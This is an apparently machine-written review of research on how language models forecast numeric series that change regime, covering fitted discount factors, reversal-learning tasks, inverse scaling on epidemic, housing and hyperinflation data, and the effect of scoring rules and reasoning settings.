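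The best γ was significantly below 1 for every model, and lower for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Zhang and colleagues show the γ values only in a chart and give no numerical recovery time. For any γ, the values from after the jump hold half of the weight after about ln 0.5/ln γ steps, or about seven steps when γ is 0.9 and one when it is 0.5.

They conclude that language models update competently but with a short memory. Their main evidence is that the gap between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total error, and the rest was the gap between the filter and the true process. That share makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the two gaps do not add up to the model's own distance from the truth. A γ below 1 is also weak evidence for steady forgetting. A forecaster who remembered everything, noticed the jump and started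 again would also fit a γ below 1 better than a γ of 1, since half of the sequence comes after the change. The fit rules out a plain average over the whole list, but it doesn't show whether a model noticed the jump or routinely gives older data less weight.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) report their fitted values in full in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Their sequence has 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. The filter keeps running counts of heads and tails. It multiplies both counts by γ before each flip, then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. Its estimate is the heads count divided by the sum of the two counts. The last two columns of the table are calculations from the fitted γ.

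| Model | Fitted γ | Weight on the new coin after 5 flips | Plain mean with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | over 99% | 2 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 97% | 3 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | over 99% | 2 flips |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 47% | 16 flips |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 98% | 3 flips |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 48% | 15 flips |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 84% | 5 flips |
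| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 38% | 21 flips |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models adjust more readily to new evidence. The table includes only three pairs of models, and the Mistral pair shows the opposite.

For these two coins, a discounted average works best with a γ of about 0.88, which gives a typical error of 0.17 in the estimated probability of heads. Weighting all flips equally gives an error of 0.27. A γ of 0.49 is hardly better, at 0.26, and a γ of 0.33 is worse, at 0.31, because an estimate based on about two flips varies widely even while the coin stays the same. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-2 discount old flips at close to the ideal rate, while half of the models in the table discount them so quickly that they gain little or nothing over equal weighting. With a γ that low, the average is close to the last-value forecast, the rule GPT-4o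 nearly followed when ranking stocks.

Model size seems to matter little in this kind of task. Gupta and colleagues also tested the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a coin with a constant bias. Larger models made no better use of the flips, and the largest was often worse. Because the coin's bias never changed, the test doesn't show whether size affects forgetting.

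The two groups disagree about the mechanism. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation, so forgetting could plausibly happen there. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attention a model gave to either part of the sequence and the quality of its estimate. Zhang and colleagues, however, found a correlation of −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B between attention to past rolls and the model's distance from its filter. They compared successive steps of a lengthening sequence, so both quantities may simply have drifted as the prompt grew.

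### From 300 to 700

The coin and the die show how the centre of a prediction moves. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) also measured the prediction's spread. They used Llama-3.2-1B, which has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a complete forecast with a mean and a standard deviation.

The researchers fed the model numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. In a stable series, the model's forecast matches the true distribution after about 100 numbers. After 1,000 numbers, they switched the mean to 700. The forecast's mean soon settled at the new level. Its standard deviation first rose, then took about 300 tokens to return to 100, which is about 150 numbers if the token count includes commas.

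Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer who assumes that every number comes from one normal distribution and has to work out its mean and spread. After n₁ old and n₂ new numbers, this observer predicts approximately

mean = (300n₁ + 700n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

standard deviation = √(100² + 400² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)²)

The model adapted to the switch much faster than the observer. A hundred numbers after the switch, the observer's mean is still only 336, with a standard deviation of 152. After a thousand, the mean is 500 and the standard deviation is 224, so its forecast is centred on a value that neither distribution often produces.

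This observer is ideal only for a process that never changes. Its predicted mean is the plain mean of all the numbers, so the comparison shows that the model doesn't weight them equally. An observer that allowed for a change would need only a few numbers to detect a jump of four standard deviations, so the comparison doesn't show that the model did as well as it could have.

Part of the spread's slower recovery is arithmetic, though Sarfati and colleagues interpret it as the model's uncertainty about what the data represent. If numbers from before the jump keep a share w of the weight, the mean falls short of 700 by 400w, while the variance is 100² + 400² × w(1 − w). At w = 0.05, the mean has reached 680, but the standard deviation is still 133 rather than 100. Under a single discount factor, the standard deviation needs about 1.7 times as many numbers to get within 5% of its target as the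 mean needs to cover 95% of the jump.

In *Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning*, Kiruluta (2026) treats in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt, with no change to the parameters) as a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Kiruluta argues that uncertainty shrinks before the estimate settles, which is the opposite of the order in the experiment. The experiment doesn't refute the theory, though, because the theory is about uncertainty in a hidden state of the model, which is a different quantity from the spread of the next number.

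The best evidence against a fixed rate of forgetting comes from a longer run of ten stretches of 1,000 numbers each, with the mean alternating between 300 and 700. Llama-3.2-1B adapted faster at later switches than at early ones, whereas a forecaster with a constant γ would adapt at the same speed every time. The model may have learned that switches happen, or it may have matched the new numbers to an earlier stretch. In either case, its response depended on the structure of the data.

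### One error or many

Soon after a jump in a series of numbers, fast forgetting and detection lead to similar forecasts. A task with several linked rules can distinguish them. Zeng and Wang (2026) used such a task in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. It has four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq", each with a correct response of left or right. After a block of 15 to 32 trials, all four correct responses reverse without warning. A session contains 10 to 16 blocks.

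Suppose the correct answer has been left for "baf" and right for "teq". The rule reverses, "baf" comes up, and the model answers left, which is now wrong. The next word is "teq". All the evidence about "teq" dates from before the reversal and points to right, so a learner that tracks each word separately will get "teq" wrong, however quickly it forgets old results. To answer left, the model has to infer from the result for "baf" that the rule has changed for every word.

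Only correct answers to words that have not appeared since the switch show that a model inferred a change of regime. A gradual return to high accuracy doesn't show this, because relearning the words one at a time would produce the same curve. Quickly correcting "baf" after an error on "baf" doesn't show it either, because a learner with a very low γ would do the same.

Zeng and Wang tested eleven base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They first discarded sessions in which the model had not learned the rule by the end of a block. They counted a remaining session as showing inference if accuracy on the first of these test trials, pooled over the switches, was significantly above 50%. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard. In those sessions, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after a switch and rose to about 80% on the next. In the others,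 accuracy recovered gradually.

The recovery looks sharp partly because of how the sessions were selected. With twelve switches, a session needs ten correct answers out of twelve to pass the test, so the sessions that pass must have high accuracy on that trial. The threshold also hides partial success, since a model that carries the change over to other words two times in three would usually fail. Average accuracy on the trial was 45% across the base models. A strict word-by-word learner would score close to zero, so the sessions without a clear pattern probably include some inference and a lot of guessing.

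People showed inference in a much larger share of sessions than models did, and in those sessions they got over 90% of these trials right. The comparison favours people because Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions for overall accuracy below 80%, a stricter filter than they applied to models.

Larger models inferred the switch more often. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and the share of sessions showing inference was 0.83, whereas results on the coin task were flat across model sizes. Applying a change seen in one word to another may take more capacity than counting heads. After fine-tuning on other sessions of the task with different made-up words, the same models showed inference in 76.1% of sessions. Separately, training the network only to represent the two rules consistently across all words raised the share to 43.2%.

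A model could answer a test trial correctly either by inferring that all the words have reversed together or by recalling an earlier block. The two rules alternate, so from the third block onwards it could find an earlier block in which "baf" had its current answer and copy the answer for "teq" from there. This is still data-attentive inference, but it would not help with a new rule. At the first switch, the model has no earlier block with the current answers to copy from, and no evidence yet from the session that all the words reverse together.

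The procedure also made the task easier for these models. After recording each prediction, Zeng and Wang added the correct response to the prompt, whatever the model had chosen, so the model never had to act on a history of its own mistakes. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) shows why this matters by testing Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a choice between two options whose rewards swap once. Most choices in this task are repeats, so a simple model that tends to repeat choices can predict reasonably well. But when Centaur made its own choices over 32 runs, it shifted away from the unrewarded option only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing that option to the end.

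### What a transformer can learn to do

These experiments leave open whether slow or indiscriminate forgetting is a limit of the network or a result of its training. Theory suggests that it is not a limit of the network. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* contains a proof that a transformer can come as close as required to the best forecast for a process that changes once at an unknown time. The proof covers linear relationships with normally distributed noise. The best forecast considers every possible change point k:

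forecast = Σ αₖ × mₖ

mₖ is the forecast from the data after point k, and αₖ is the probability, given all the data, that the change happened at k. When the jump is large compared with the noise, nearly all the probability moves to the true change point, and the forecast approaches the one based only on data since the change.

The proof builds such a network by hand. One layer computes running totals, and the next subtracts the total at each possible change point from the latest total, which leaves the sum of the data after that point. Later layers turn these sums into forecasts and probabilities. More possible change points require more attention heads, the units that look up earlier positions.

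The researchers trained small transformers to test whether training would find such a network, since the proof shows only that one exists. Each training sequence had thirty steps and one change between steps 10 and 20. The models closely matched the best forecast without being given the timing of the change. Their error still rose almost tenfold at the change and took several observations to come down, which is unavoidable for any forecaster that has to detect the change from the data.

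In a variant, the new relationship was nearly the reverse of the old one, and the researchers told the model when the change would come. The model learned to reverse its old estimate instead of discarding it. With the made-up words, a forecaster also needs to recognise the reversal and use the old answers, because one who merely forgot them would have to guess.

Other processes drift instead of jumping, and for those a fixed discount can be a good choice. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, study a model that has to predict y from x while the weights w linking them follow an autoregressive process:

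yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ = ρwᵢ₋₁ + noise

Qin and colleagues use a network with a single layer of gated linear attention, a simplified form of attention. At each step, the network multiplies its stored summary of the past by a discount factor γ and then adds the new example. The paper writes λ for this factor and γ for the persistence ρ. Qin and colleagues prove that training from a suitable starting point converges to the best possible parameters for a given γ. They also derive exact formulas for the remaining error, both on the process the network was trained on and on a different one.

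The error depends on γ and ρ together. In two simplified cases with many input variables, the error is lowest when γ equals ρ. The intuition is that an example from k steps ago reflects the current weights only to the extent ρᵏ. The researchers warn that γ = ρ is not the best choice in general, but in their simulations the best γ was also below 1 when the weights drifted.

The result gives a reason for a network to discount old evidence, but it applies only loosely to the experiments above. The weights drift a little at every step and never jump. Llama and the other models tested also use ordinary attention, which has no built-in discount factor, so any forgetting must come from what they learned in training.

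### Predictions without written reasoning

Zhang et al., Gupta et al. and Sarfati et al. measured next-token probabilities, as Zeng and Wang did for their open models. None of these models wrote a reasoning trace before predicting. Zeng and Wang also tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed inference more often than the open models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

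The results therefore describe what a network does with a list in a single pass. They can show that a model ignored old values or gave them the wrong weight, but without a trace they can't show that it detected a jump and then discounted it. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, so, as Gupta and colleagues point out, it can't be applied directly to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Most of the models in these studies are small and now old.

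A reasoning model might do better with the same input. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports such a difference for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, acting as agents that must not issue commands forbidden by a set of locks, which change during the task. When the agents wrote out their reasoning just before acting, their actions followed the latest change. Without this reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers about the locks favoured the outdated setting. The finding may not carry over to forecasts, because noisy numbers don't have a definite state as a lock does.

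The series that falls from 2 to −2 would make a simple test for a reasoning model, which can give its forecast as a single number. After five new values, a typical forecast near 1.64 would point to the plain mean, and one near 0.36 to slow forgetting. A forecast near −2 could come from detecting the change or from very fast forgetting. The experimenter could distinguish these two by extending the new regime to 50 values and repeating the test with fresh noise. Forecasts from a model that averages everything since the change would then vary by only about 0.14, while those from a model with γ = 0.5 would still vary by 0.58.

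## Rapid growth that reverses

When the average jumps, a forecaster can see the change in the latest values. A reversal of rapid growth is harder to predict, because the forecaster often has to make the prediction while the growth continues. Suppose infections have risen by 10% a day for 60 days. If that continues, they will be 17 times as high after another 30 days and nearly 500 million times as high after 210, so the growth has to stop at some point. A forecaster can work out the growth rate from the 60 values, but because the growth has been steady, they give no sign of when it will end.

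Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested about thirty language models on series of this kind and found that the more capable models tended to forecast worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score that ran from 114 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 155 for Claude Opus 4.6. They then calculated the rank correlation between this index and forecast accuracy, where +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 that it always forecasts worse.

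### Scoring a range of possible values

For each future value, the models forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The outcome should fall below a good 90th-percentile forecast nine times in ten.

Pinball loss scores each of these numbers separately. For a level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile), a forecast q and an outcome y,

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is at or below q

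A high 90th-percentile forecast can score worse than a lower one on most series and still be the right forecast. The penalty per unit is nine times larger when the forecast is too low than when it is too high, which makes the true 90th percentile the best forecast on average. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 1,000 has a penalty of 0.1 × 900 = 90, and a forecast of 200 has a penalty of 10. If the outcome is 1,000, the forecast of 200 has a penalty of 0.9 × 800 = 720, and the forecast of 1,000 has none. If one series in five ends at 1,000 and the rest end at 100, always forecasting 1,000 gives an average penalty of 72, while always forecasting 200 gives 152.

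The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole forecast. If F(z) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to z, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels, so twice the average over a few levels approximates it. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, describe this shortcut, which the main COVID-19 forecasting projects used. Merrill and colleagues instead joined the five percentiles with straight lines and scored the resulting curve.

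The table compares two forecasts that differ only in their upper half, for an outcome of 100.

| Percentile | Forecast A | Loss | Forecast B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 60 | 4 | 60 | 4 |
| 25th | 80 | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 50th | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 75th | 130 | 7.5 | 400 | 75 |
| 90th | 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Approximate CRPS | | 10.6 | | 69.6 |

A yes/no question may not distinguish the two forecasts. The usual measure for such questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both forecasts put a 75% chance on a value above 80, so both score 0.0625. With a threshold of 150, forecast A would score better. At 900, forecast B still gives a 12.5% chance of a higher value, but this adds a penalty of only about 0.016. The Brier score for a single question can't exceed 1, but the CRPS adds up the Brier scores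 at every possible threshold, so its penalty for a wildly high estimate has no upper limit.

### Simulated epidemics

To test rapid growth under controlled conditions, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 epidemics with the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Each day,

new infections = β × S × I / N

recoveries = γ × I

While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows by a fixed proportion each day, β − γ, where β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. On a random day between 70 and 149, an intervention cuts β by 30% to 70%. The models received the first 60 daily counts as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

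Across 27 models, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, with a 95% interval from −0.83 to −0.26. In a control experiment, the series grew linearly, crashed in the same way and then resumed its climb. The correlation was +0.61 across 30 models, so the stronger models forecast better, and it was +0.70 in a version with a permanent drop. In an appendix to the paper, the control's correlation is reported as "null at all horizons", which contradicts the main text. Under either result, a crash alone did not put stronger models at a disadvantage.

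Compounding explains much of the contrast, because the same habit of following the trend produces a much larger error when growth is exponential. If a model continues a straight line that has risen from zero for 60 days, its forecast for 210 days later is 4.5 times the latest value. If it continues 10% daily growth for the same 210 days, its forecast is nearly 500 million times the latest value.

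Merrill and colleagues conclude that the effect needs both accelerating growth and a reversal. They did not test accelerating growth that continues, because they expected it to show no effect and so add little. That leaves their claim that a reversal is necessary without a control. The test could also have shown whether the stronger models gain as much when growth continues as they lose when it stops.

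Another problem is that, under the published parameters, many of these epidemics would start to decline without any intervention. With every parameter near the middle of its range, daily infections grow by about 26% a day at first but by less than 20% a day at the end of the 60-day history, because the disease is running out of susceptible people. They peak around day 67, before the earliest possible intervention. The fastest epidemics would peak within the history. If the code follows the published description, some of the series contained a warning of the reversal, and a model that continued the early growth rate did not read the data closely enough.

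### Treasuries in a strategy game

The team first noticed the pattern in Freeciv, an open-source game in which rival civilisations found cities, collect taxes and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark built on the game. Computer players play a full game, and a forecaster receives a report of several hundred lines on the state of the world at turn 60. The forecaster then answers questions about every 30th turn from 90 to 270. Since the game is simulated, no model can have seen the outcome in training.

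One report lists a civilisation's treasury every five turns. The treasury was 104 on turn 30 and 279 on turn 60. If it kept growing at that proportional rate, it would reach about 280,000 by turn 270, while a straight line through the same two points gives about 1,500. The last three increases were 37, 34 and 30, so growth was already slowing. In 91% of the game's worlds, the treasury later fell by more than 40% from its peak.

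At turn 90, stronger models made better forecasts, with a correlation of +0.67 over six kinds of quantity. At turn 270 they made worse ones, with a correlation of −0.42 across 28 models (interval −0.72 to −0.02). The correlation at turn 270 was negative for the four quantities that often decline (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and positive for the two that seldom or never do (technologies and overall score). But only the treasury result was significant by itself. The correlation for the other three quantities that often decline was −0.26, which could be chance.

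The models read the reports accurately but mispredicted how the numbers would change. When Lee and colleagues asked about values already printed in the reports, the nine models they examined most closely made almost no errors.

Yes/no questions about the same worlds gave the opposite ranking, with a correlation of +0.45. To check that the wording did not cause the difference, Merrill and colleagues converted the percentile forecasts for the four decline-prone quantities into yes/no forecasts of whether each value would exceed the median outcome. The same answers gave a correlation of +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS. However, stronger models do not always do better on yes/no questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of prediction markets, reports Brier scores near 0.19 for all four Claude models it tested, with Opus 4.6 slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

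### Diseases, house prices and hyperinflation

The real series came from four sources. For COVID-19, the models received 60 days of case counts from each of 60 countries. For house prices, they received 60 months of an index for each of 19 American metropolitan areas, ending in December 2005, shortly before the crash. The hyperinflation data were monthly consumer prices from 12 episodes in ten countries. The measles data covered 1,339 seasons in individual US states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. For each season, the models received 12 weeks of counts, starting when cases began to rise. In the basic version of every test, the numbers had no labels.

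| Data | Rank correlation at long range | Models | How the researchers chose the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | 27 | Reversal built in |
| Straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 | 30 | Crash built in |
| Strategy game | −0.42 | 28 | Not chosen for a reversal |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | 28 | Not chosen for a reversal |
| COVID-19 | −0.54 | 30 | Known reversal |
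| House prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | 30 | Known reversal |
| Hyperinflation, 12 to 48 months ahead | −0.59 | 30 | Known reversal |
| Influenza, recent seasons | +0.14 | 27 | Not chosen for a reversal |
| Influenza, 1919–1951 | +0.22 | 7 | Explosive epidemics only |

As in the game, stronger models were at a disadvantage on measles only when forecasting further ahead. They forecast better than weaker models at two weeks, with a correlation of +0.64, but this advantage had gone by eight weeks.

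Merrill and colleagues included influenza as a case where they expected no effect, since flu rises much less steeply than a severe measles outbreak. Neither flu result differs clearly from zero. With 27 models, though, a correlation of +0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to +0.5, so a weaker version of the effect is still possible.

### Size and later training in Llama-3.1

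The thirty models differ in size, age, training data and maker, so for a cleaner comparison Merrill and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They gave all four models the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a crash. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, the researchers used Gruver and colleagues' number-continuation method and scored ten continuations per series.

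The table gives the median CRPS across series at 210 days.

| Model | Epidemics | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70B instruction-tuned | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405B base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405B instruction-tuned | 23,000 | 5.4 |

The 405B base model had about 3.6 times the median error of the 70B base model on epidemics. Between the instruction-tuned versions, the difference was 100 times. Instruction tuning had a far larger effect on the 405B model, where it multiplied the error at least tenfold in 63% of the epidemics. It did the same in 41% of them for the 70B model, though the median error barely changed. Neither model size nor instruction tuning made much difference on straight lines, and at 16 days all four models had similar errors on the epidemics too.

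The largest instruction-tuned model had an average error of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ by the researchers' preferred measure, which leaves out the most extreme tenth of series at each end. The simulated populations had at most a million people. An error that large shows that some continuations grew exponentially, but it is a poor measure of how bad a typical forecast was, and the medians are more informative.

This is the best evidence that size itself contributes, because the two base models come from the same family and differ mainly in number of parameters. It is less clear which part of the later training made the predictions worse. Meta's procedure combines instruction tuning, learning from human preferences and safety training, and the test gave a chat model a bare list of numbers, which is not how people normally use one. None of the four models wrote any reasoning.

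### Where the higher upper estimates help and hurt

Merrill and colleagues attribute the pattern to stronger models detecting the growth more accurately and raising their upper estimates to follow it, while leaving their lower estimates unchanged. This is consistent with the AR(1) experiment, where larger models estimated persistence better. In the game, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while the correlation at the 10th percentile hardly changed.

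They call the behaviour "overcommitment", but the word fits their own figures poorly. Stronger models gave wider ranges, and their 90th percentiles were better calibrated, meaning that the share of outcomes below them was closer to 90%. In the game's last round, averaged over all models, only 61% of outcomes for the four decline-prone quantities fell below the 90th percentile. For measles 16 weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes fell below the 90th percentile and 10% below the median, so most of the forecasts were much too low.

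That makes the paper's explanation of the measles results hard to accept as it stands. It attributes the stronger models' poor scores to ordinary seasons, when a high upper estimate was far above a low outcome. But if outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile about four times out of five, overshooting was uncommon, and the average must depend on a few enormous errors. The size of the averages supports this. The three Mistral models, in the lower half of the capability range, had a mean CRPS of about 400 cases, whereas o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast each had more than 100,000.

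The researchers also scored the measles forecasts as yes/no questions at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. Stronger models did better at every threshold. Since the CRPS adds up the Brier score over all thresholds, their disadvantage on the CRPS most likely comes from higher thresholds, which few outcomes reached. The paper recommends testing a few high thresholds as an alternative to the CRPS, but here that would have missed the disadvantage unless the tester chose levels beyond ordinary experience.

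The lower estimates may be the more serious failure. By turns 240 and 270 of the game, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. Capability made no measurable difference to how often this happened. A forecaster who knows the past growth rate well still needs to know how often such growth ends in collapse, and has to learn that from other civilisations, epidemics or housing booms.

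### Brazil's hyperinflation

A model may have that knowledge and not use it. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 hyperinflation episodes, and the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Both misses concerned Indonesia in 1993–97, where the currency collapsed only at the end of the period.

In one forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 received Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989 and a sentence describing the type of data. Before giving its numbers, it wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". It then wrote that it was following the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Compounding can easily produce errors this large, since prices that rise 40% a month for four years end up about ten million times higher.

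This resembles the third kind of failure described at the start, in which a model notices a change and discards it, but here the change was still only a possibility. Mentioning that possibility had no visible effect on the median. A forecaster who gave currency reform a 50% chance would have had to put the median far below the trend.

This is a single example, and the sentence the model wrote may not reflect how it arrived at its numbers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed influential sources from the prompts of models trained for forecasting, and the forecast often changed while the reasoning trace stayed the same.

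### Naming the data and warning about the trend

Telling the models what the numbers measured could let them use any knowledge they had of epidemics and crises, but the effect depended on the subject. When the models were told the country and start date for COVID-19, the correlation between model strength and forecast accuracy rose from −0.49 to +0.39, so stronger models forecast better. (The baseline differs slightly from the one above because a different set of models qualified.) For house prices, the correlation rose by 0.86 and became positive. Stronger models' disadvantage shrank by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, but did not change for hyperinflation.

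Memory may partly explain the COVID-19 and housing results. A model that reads "Italy" and a date in early 2020, or the name of an American city and prices up to December 2005, may recall what happened next. A fairer test on the measles data added one sentence saying that the series showed a communicable disease in a population, without naming the disease, place or year. The correlation moved from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks. Knowing the kind of process evidently helped, though with 23 models the estimates of these changes are imprecise.

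The one-sentence general warning was that "the current trend may or may not continue". With the warning, the correlation was −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation, both close to the results without it. For house prices, the correlation changed from −0.67 without the warning to −0.26 with it. The warning doesn't include how often such trends end or how far values then fall, so it gives a model nothing to calculate with. In the experiments on random series and stock returns, a prompt that described the particular error also helped more than general advice.

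These correlations compare models with one another, so a value near zero means that stronger models no longer tend to forecast worse than weaker ones. All of the forecasts could still be poor.

### Reasoning settings

Most of these results come from models that did little or no reasoning before they answered. In all the experiments on epidemics, prices and diseases, Merrill and colleagues set reasoning models to their lowest effort and left extended thinking off in Claude models. Only two versions of Grok reasoned by default. In the game, each of the 28 models ran on its default setting. Of these, 11 reasoned, 6 could have but did not, and 11 lacked the ability.

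Among the 11 models that reasoned, the correlation at turn 270 was −0.56, compared with −0.42 for the whole group. The paper takes this as a sign that low reasoning effort, if anything, weakened the effect in the other experiments. Eleven models are too few to support that, with a p-value of 0.073 and an approximate 95% interval from −0.87 to just above zero. Restricting the test to the four quantities that often decline gives stronger evidence, a correlation of −0.73, but from the same 11 models. More importantly, the six models with reasoning switched off also had a stronger correlation than the whole group, at −0.79, so the comparison gives no reason to think that reasoning made forecasts worse.

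It also compares different models, when the useful comparison is one model with and without reasoning. The researchers made that comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 300 measles series each. At 16 weeks, errors ranged from 520 to 628, and extended thinking raised the error of Opus by 3.7 and lowered that of Sonnet by 5.1 and GPT-5.1 by 22.4. The changes were even smaller at 20 weeks. GPT-5.1's error fell more at 8 and 12 weeks, by about 44.

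Extended thinking therefore did not fix these three models' long-range forecasts or make them much worse. Adding the three new sets of scores moved the correlation at 16 weeks only from −0.25 to −0.22. But the prompts in this test identified the data as measles, which had already weakened the inverse scaling. It is still unknown how a reasoning model would handle the unlabelled series, where the inverse scaling was strongest.

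### Raw units, chosen series and the capability index

How much of the finding comes from the scoring? Bosse and colleagues show that errors in raw counts punish too much growth more than too little. Suppose the true growth rate is r per day, and one forecaster assumes r − ε while another assumes r + ε. After t days, their errors stand in the ratio

error from undershooting / error from overshooting = e^(−εt)

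When ε is two percentage points, the penalty for undershooting is 55% of the penalty for overshooting after 30 days, and 1.5% after 210 days. A cautious forecaster therefore gains a large advantage at long range without knowing more about the epidemic.

Scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes removes this imbalance by measuring the error in the growth rate. In the example with an outcome of 100, the 90th-percentile forecast of 1,000 is then penalized about three times as much as the forecast of 200, instead of nine times. When Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub this way, missing a downturn after a peak counted for less. The models' overall ranking also changed, although their rankings on single forecasts mostly stayed the same. The overall ranking changed because it was based on average scores, which a few large numbers dominate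 in raw units.

Merrill and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by saying that the size of the overshoot is the failure they want to measure. That is a fair point for someone ordering hospital beds. They divided the hyperinflation scores by the scale of each series, but this doesn't remove the imbalance between high and low misses. The measles result looks the most likely to change on a log scale, since it seems to depend on rare huge errors. The large increase in median error for the instruction-tuned 405B Llama would probably shrink but not disappear, and a forecast seven million times too high would score badly on any scale.

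*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can discredit even the most skilful forecaster. If 90 of 100 booms continue and 10 collapse, a forecaster who gives each a 10% chance of collapse is perfectly calibrated but will look foolish if scored only on the 10. The researchers chose COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series that they already knew had reversed, and every simulated epidemic reverses by construction. They acknowledge that these tests can't show how often models would fail in practice.

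That leaves the game and measles, where the intervals only just exclude zero. The measles correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 without the three Mistral models. The game correlation stayed negative whichever company's models the researchers removed, and it strengthened to between −0.55 and −0.68 when they used one model from each family of releases. On this evidence, inverse scaling is plausible on series that nobody chose for their crashes, but the effect is weaker than the headline −0.62 suggests. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

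The capability index combines many skills, so a correlation with it can't show which trait of the stronger models raised their upper estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index, which estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together and places them on one scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences between them. Among ten OpenAI models, the correlation for the decline-prone quantities in the game was −0.80, but those models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and still differ in most other respects.

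## Public forecasting benchmarks with and without reasoning

Most of the series discussed so far were random or simulated, or had a sharp change that the researchers knew about in advance. People more often need forecasts of ordinary series such as power load, traffic or sales, which have seasonal patterns and slow trends. Written reasoning could help with these series by letting a model detect a seasonal pattern or a trend that has flattened.

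*Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces REC4TS, a benchmark built to test whether reasoning helps forecasting. "System 1" and "System 2" are the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for fast and slow thinking, used here for ordinary language models and reasoning models.

### Eight series and three pairs of models

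Liu and colleagues paired an ordinary model with a reasoning model from each of three companies: OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek's V3 with R1. The eight series cover chicken prices, drought, the trade balance, gasoline prices, the share of patients with flu, disaster grants, unemployment and travel volume. Gasoline and flu are weekly and the rest are monthly. Each model received the last 96 values of a series with their dates and forecast the next three or six months. In half of the tests, it also received summaries of web pages from the same period.

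The basic prompt named the data and asked the model, as an expert, to "predict the trends" between two dates. That wording may itself encourage a model to extend a straight line.

The researchers also tried three ways to improve the ordinary models' forecasts. With step-by-step prompting, they told the model to analyse historical trends, identify patterns and then predict. With self-correction, the model revised its own forecast. Self-consistency combined three forecasts from the model.

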